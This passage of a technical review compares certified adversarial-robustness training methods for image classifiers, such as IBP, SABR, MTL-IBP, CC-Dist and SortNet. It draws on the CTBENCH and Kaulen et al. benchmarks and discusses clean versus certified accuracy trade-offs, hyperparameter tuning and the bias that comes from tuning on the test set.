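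De Palma and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 at large radii, shallower networks trained for longer resisted attacks better when trained with IBP alone than with ten-step PGD. Mao and colleagues had found a similar advantage for several certified training methods at 8/255. But such comparisons depend heavily on how well the adversarial training was done. At 8/255, the CNN7 that Mao and colleagues trained with PGD withstood attacks on 35.93% of images, whereas the CC-Dist teacher, also a CNN7 trained with PGD, withstood AutoAttack on 41.62%, almost five points more than its student. Networks of this size can therefore be considerably more robust at 8/255 than the earlier comparison between PGD and IBP training suggested, although no certified training method has yet made this robustness provable.

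## Which training method gives the best trade-off between clean and certified accuracy?

The settings of a training method determine how its networks balance clean and certified accuracy, so no single pair of accuracies describes a method. Suppose two methods can each produce three networks, with these clean and certified accuracies:

| Method | Low regularisation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
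| A | 82% / 60% | 80% / 62% | 76% / 63% |
| B | 81% / 58% | 79% / 63% | 77% / 65% |

Neither method gives a better trade-off overall, because their Pareto fronts cross. A has higher clean and certified accuracy than B among networks with low regularisation, but B is higher on both among those with high regularisation. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs 80% clean accuracy, and B for anyone who needs 64% certified accuracy. Adding the two accuracies doesn't identify a better method either, because the sum is 142 for all four networks on the combined front.

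Researchers have tuned their methods for different trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues aimed for the highest certified accuracy in CTBENCH, while De Palma and colleagues used the sum of the two. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most other papers don't disclose their tuning criterion.

### CTBENCH: the same code and verifier for every method

Papers on certified training have often taken results for competing methods from older publications, which used different verifiers and training schedules. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues implemented six methods in one library, trained CNN7 with each, and certified the networks using MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They used one fixed random seed, whereas earlier papers had often reported the best of three runs.

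Mao and colleagues also corrected how earlier programs handled BatchNorm. The attack typically used running averages from past batches, while the clean loss used the current batch's statistics, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. CTBENCH uses the current batch for both. This allowed Mao and colleagues to add a share of clean loss to every method, as Gowal and colleagues had done with $\kappa$. At small radii, a share of up to 30% could greatly improve both clean and certified accuracy. They also tuned the penalty on large weights because networks trained with the published settings often overfitted.

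Certified accuracy was higher than published in 26 of 30 cases. At 2/255, however, five of the six methods had lower clean accuracy than published, so part of the improvement came from trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

The older methods had the most to gain from better tuning, which reduced the lead of the newer ones. Here is MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy, in percentage points:

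| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Published lead | Lead in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

MTL-IBP keeps most of its lead over IBP on colour photographs at small radii, but almost none of it elsewhere. On MNIST at radius 0.3, both methods averaged 93.82% over three runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99% (standard deviation 0.28 points) and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% (0.18 points).

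For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, most of the improvement came from tuning. With the published settings, the new code raised certified accuracy from 93.10% to 93.18%, and tuning then raised it to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that one cannot in general separate the effect of the code from that of tuning, because the BatchNorm correction made new settings possible.

CTBENCH did not tune all methods equally. For SABR, it mostly kept the published subselection ratio $\lambda$ or increased it. With $\lambda = 0.4$ on TinyImageNet, SABR certified 20.96% of images, fewer than CROWN-IBP at 22.14%. De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% with $\lambda = 0.01$, so SABR's low rank in CTBENCH is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

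### How the trained networks differ

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues also counted how many of the six networks certified each CIFAR-10 test picture. At 2/255, all six certified 4,311 pictures and none certified 2,350. If the networks had failed independently, these counts would have been about 507 and 35. At 8/255, all six certified 2,268 pictures and none certified 5,206. Some pictures therefore seem to be hard for every method, and Mao and colleagues suggest introducing training pictures in order of difficulty.

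The networks still differ in which images they certify. At 2/255, 76.5% of the test images were certified by at least one network, while the best single network certified 64.41%. This doesn't directly give a better classifier, because without the label one doesn't know which network to trust.

Certified accuracy at small radii fell steadily as propagation tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At large radii, networks with similar tightness could have quite different certified accuracies, so loosening the bounds does not reliably improve a network there.

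The share of active neurons tracked accuracy less consistently. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP but had higher clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they left more active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of the certified training methods kept many neurons active. Shi and colleagues had assumed that switching neurons off is harmful, but these results suggest that it isn't always, though a method may need to keep more neurons active when the task is harder.

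The choice between modern verifiers hardly affects the results. On CIFAR-10, MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. This makes it easier to compare CTBENCH with studies that used OVAL.

### Searching for whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP by their Pareto fronts. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 trials, with each trial training one CNN7 on one combination of settings. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries the settings expected to extend the front most. The searches covered the learning rate, the optimiser, the training schedule, the penalties, the training radius and each method's own coefficients.

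Kaulen and colleagues used only IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to estimate certified accuracy during the search, because running branch-and-bound on every trial would have taken too long. They then verified a selection of networks from each front with αβ-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

This table combines both studies. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The cells for Kaulen and colleagues give the two ends of each front.

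| Training | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues, highest clean | 75.26 / 54.29 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 34.24 / 20.79 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues, highest certified | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
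| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues, highest clean | 79.49 / 54.13 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 32.38 / 20.71 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues, highest certified | 76.33 / 60.94 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues, highest clean | 83.10 / 60.03 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 42.27 / 23.13 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues, highest certified | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
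| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues, highest clean | 81.54 / 62.82 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 39.80 / 30.45 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues, highest certified | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |

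Each data point from Kaulen and colleagues comes from a single training run. When they repeated runs with three seeds, standard deviations reached 0.5 points, so they disregard differences smaller than that.

### Small radii: SABR and MTL-IBP

At 2/255, every network on the combined front was trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. SABR is better where clean accuracy is high. One of its networks reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, beating the MTL-IBP network with the highest clean accuracy on both. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but its lead over SABR is only 12 images in 10,000, which is well within the noise.

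The two methods differ more on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP has 1.8 points more certified accuracy than SABR, while SABR can reach about 2.5 points more clean accuracy. However, both MTL-IBP networks on that front have $\alpha = 0.001$, the smallest value the search allowed. A smaller value would probably have given higher clean accuracy, so the limit may explain part of SABR's advantage.

CROWN-IBP improved more than any other method at 2/255. One CROWN-IBP network matched the method's certified accuracy in CTBENCH, 57.11%, with ten points more clean accuracy. Some of this gain may come from computing the bounds differently, because CTBENCH used a faster version that bounds the loss directly instead of each margin. At its highest certified accuracy, CROWN-IBP is now only about 3.6 points behind SABR in both clean and certified accuracy. Methods have therefore improved since 2019, but by less than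 the original publications suggest.

### The larger radius: four similar methods

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP give the best results where clean accuracy is highest. IBP reaches 62.20% clean accuracy, about three points more than SABR or MTL-IBP at their best, but certifies only 28.33% of images. MTL-IBP and SABR are better where certified accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP reaches 35.74% certified accuracy. IBP's best certified accuracy is 0.39 points lower, which is again within the noise.

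In their search, Kaulen and colleagues let IBP and CROWN-IBP mix in clean loss through $\kappa$, but not SABR or MTL-IBP, even though CTBENCH had found that this helped both on some benchmarks. This may explain why the older methods reach the highest clean accuracies. The search also capped SABR's $\lambda$ at 0.5, although Müller and colleagues had used 0.7 at this radius. The SABR network with the highest certified accuracy used this maximum, so SABR could probably certify slightly more with a larger $\lambda$.

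On MNIST at 0.3, the methods are practically tied. IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 93.73% and SABR 93.55%, all with a time limit of 300 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues think IBP-based training has probably reached its limit on this benchmark.

### Which settings matter

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explains. The coefficients that balance attacks against bounds, $\lambda$ in SABR and $\alpha$ in MTL-IBP, were highly important on every benchmark. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the highly important setting was $\kappa$. Kaulen and colleagues list the settings of two or three networks per front, and the table shows the range of values in those networks. A radius factor of 1.5 means training used 1.5 times the normal radius.

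| Setting | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR: $\lambda$ | 0.012–0.029 | 0.305–0.5 | 0.001–0.002 |
| SABR: training radius factor | 1.1–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.3–1.8 |
| SABR: attack radius factor | 2.6–2.9 | 1.3–2.7 | 1.8–2.7 |
| MTL-IBP: $\alpha$ | 0.001–0.002 | 0.216–0.5 | 0.001 |
| MTL-IBP: attack radius factor | 1.9–2.3 | 1.0 | 2.2–2.3 |
| IBP: final $\kappa$ | 0.18–0.89 | 0.46–0.72 | 0.87–0.93 |
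| CROWN-IBP: final $\beta$ | 0.87–1 | 0–0.06 | 0.63–0.75 |

At the small radii, $\lambda$ is far below the values Müller and colleagues first used, which were 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, SABR now propagates a box so small that it is close to adversarial training with a slightly stronger constraint.

The search sets the final $\kappa$ as a fraction of the starting one, so I calculated the values of $\kappa$ by multiplying the starting value by that fraction.

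In IBP training, clean loss can make up half or more of the final loss. CTBENCH tried at most 30%, and Shi and colleagues left it out. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that removing clean loss was a mistake. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, the search selected nearly the same values of $\beta$ that Zhang and colleagues chose in 2019. With those values, the tight bound is kept at 2/255 and dropped at 8/255.

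Training with a radius larger than the test radius also helps more than earlier work suggested. CTBENCH and Kaulen et al. independently chose a training radius about 1.5 times the test radius for SABR at 2/255 when aiming for high certified accuracy. For IBP at 8/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy was trained at 1.47 times the test radius.

The studies disagree about how strong the training attack should be. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP certified fewer images when the attack used more than one step, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In the later study, however, the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 used ten steps, and those on TinyImageNet used seven. The best number of steps may depend on the other settings.

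Kaulen and colleagues also tested whether all the hyperparameters need to be tuned together. They took the published settings for MTL-IBP, varied only $\alpha$ over 20 values and certified the networks with CROWN. The resulting front was about as good as the one from the full search at 8/255, but the full search found better networks at 2/255. Someone who already has good settings can therefore get much of the front by varying only $\alpha$.

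### Tuning on the test set

For most of these results, researchers chose the settings on the same images they used to report accuracy, so some settings look good only because they happen to suit those images or that training run. CTBENCH tuned this way, and so did Kaulen and colleagues in their main comparison, to match earlier work.

Kaulen and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set were strictly better for all four methods, and at 8/255 they were better almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated performance. They show the gap only in plots, without giving a number. If the final networks trained on only the remaining 40,000 images, part of the gap comes from less training data.

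If 300 settings were equally good and their measured accuracies differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of them would look roughly 1.4 points better than it really is. In practice the error should be smaller, because many of the 300 settings are clearly worse and have no chance of coming first.

The problem is also smaller when researchers tune only one coefficient. When De Palma and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for CC-IBP at 2/255 on held-out images, they got the same value as before, and both accuracies stayed within 0.2 points of the original results. But the other settings still came from tuning on the test set.

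Tuning on the test set probably affects the absolute accuracies more than the ranking, since every method in the same comparison benefits from it, but leads of a few tenths of a percentage point are too small to trust.

### Networks that are robust by construction

One can also limit how much a network's output changes by choosing its architecture. In a 1-Lipschitz network for ℓ∞ perturbations, no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If every pixel value moves by at most $\epsilon$, the correct score falls by at most $\epsilon$ and another score rises by at most $\epsilon$, so

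$$m_i(x') \ \ge\ m_i(x) - 2\epsilon .$$

A clean margin above $2\epsilon$ (about 0.063 at $\epsilon = 8/255$) therefore proves robustness. Verification takes one pass through the network and needs no branch-and-bound.

Every layer has to stay within the limit. Sorting does, because if no number in a list changes by more than $\epsilon$, no entry of the sorted list does either. SortNet uses sorting in place of ReLUs, and De Palma describes it as the best-performing of these architectures.

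At 8/255, SortNet is clearly ahead of every other method in the table, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. The IBP-based networks with similar clean accuracy reach about 35% certified accuracy, and none exceeds 35.74%. At 2/255, SortNet falls well behind SABR and MTL-IBP. Its 1-Lipschitz limit applies to every input, including those far from any real image, whereas certified training constrains the network only around the training data. This may be a greater disadvantage at small radii, where a verifier can prove robustness without such a strict limit.

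Randomised smoothing is not competitive for these perturbations. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with a recent adaptive version of it on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, its highest certified accuracy was 51.98%, with 65.47% clean accuracy, so even IBP did better on both. At 8/255, the smoothing method's certified accuracy was at most 14.57%.

### Distillation, extra data and ImageNet

CC-Dist, De Palma's distillation method, is the strongest newer method in this family. At 2/255, it averages 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy with a verification limit of 600 seconds per image, about level with the best SABR networks from the large search. On TinyImageNet, it reaches 43.86% clean accuracy, higher than any network in the table, and 27.61% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP certifies about three points more there, but its clean accuracy is four points lower.

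This comparison is somewhat unfair to CC-Dist because its results are averages over six runs, while points on a searched front can benefit from a lucky run. Nobody in these studies has tuned CC-Dist as thoroughly as Kaulen and colleagues tuned the other methods, so it could achieve a better trade-off with more tuning.

De Palma notes that additional generated images also improve 1-Lipschitz networks, but his networks, like those from CTBENCH and Kaulen, were trained only on the standard datasets. The table therefore cannot show how much extra data would help IBP-based training.

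CC-Dist has the highest average certified accuracy so far among these methods on downscaled ImageNet, at 14.12%. The ranking on this dataset is less certain because neither common comparison covers ImageNet. Attacks failed on 18.35% of images, so a perfect verifier could certify at most about four percentage points more.

### Choosing a method

At a small radius, SABR with a very small $\lambda$ and an attack that searches beyond the perturbation set is a good choice for high clean accuracy. CC-Dist is an alternative for those who can also train a teacher. MTL-IBP is better when certified accuracy matters most, although on CIFAR-10 the two methods are so close that either will do.

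These recommendations hold if there is enough compute for branch-and-bound. Mao and colleagues also certified their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with CROWN-IBP bounds alone, and the ranking almost reversed. Certified accuracy fell from 64.41% to 23.31% for the MTL-IBP network and from 63.61% to 44.79% for the SABR network, while the IBP network still reached 54.57%. When many images have to be verified quickly, the better options are therefore to train with IBP or CROWN-IBP, or to tune the newer methods for a fast verifier.

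At a large radius, SortNet is the best choice on CIFAR-10 if its architecture suits the application. Among ordinary ReLU networks, IBP with some clean loss mixed in is a sensible default. It certifies nearly as many images as the newer methods, and in CTBENCH it trained in about three hours at 8/255, compared with six for MTL-IBP and eleven for SABR. MTL-IBP is worth the extra training time if the goal is a few more points of clean accuracy at nearly the same certified accuracy.

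Tuning any of these methods takes far longer than a single training run. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 96 GPU-hours to search for IBP's front and 227 for SABR's. SABR's search on TinyImageNet took about 1,500 GPU-hours. Half as many trials usually gave a good approximation, though on TinyImageNet the second half still enlarged the area under SABR's front by 9%. A practitioner should run the search on held-out images, decide in advance how much clean accuracy the application can give up, and use the test set only once, on the chosen network.
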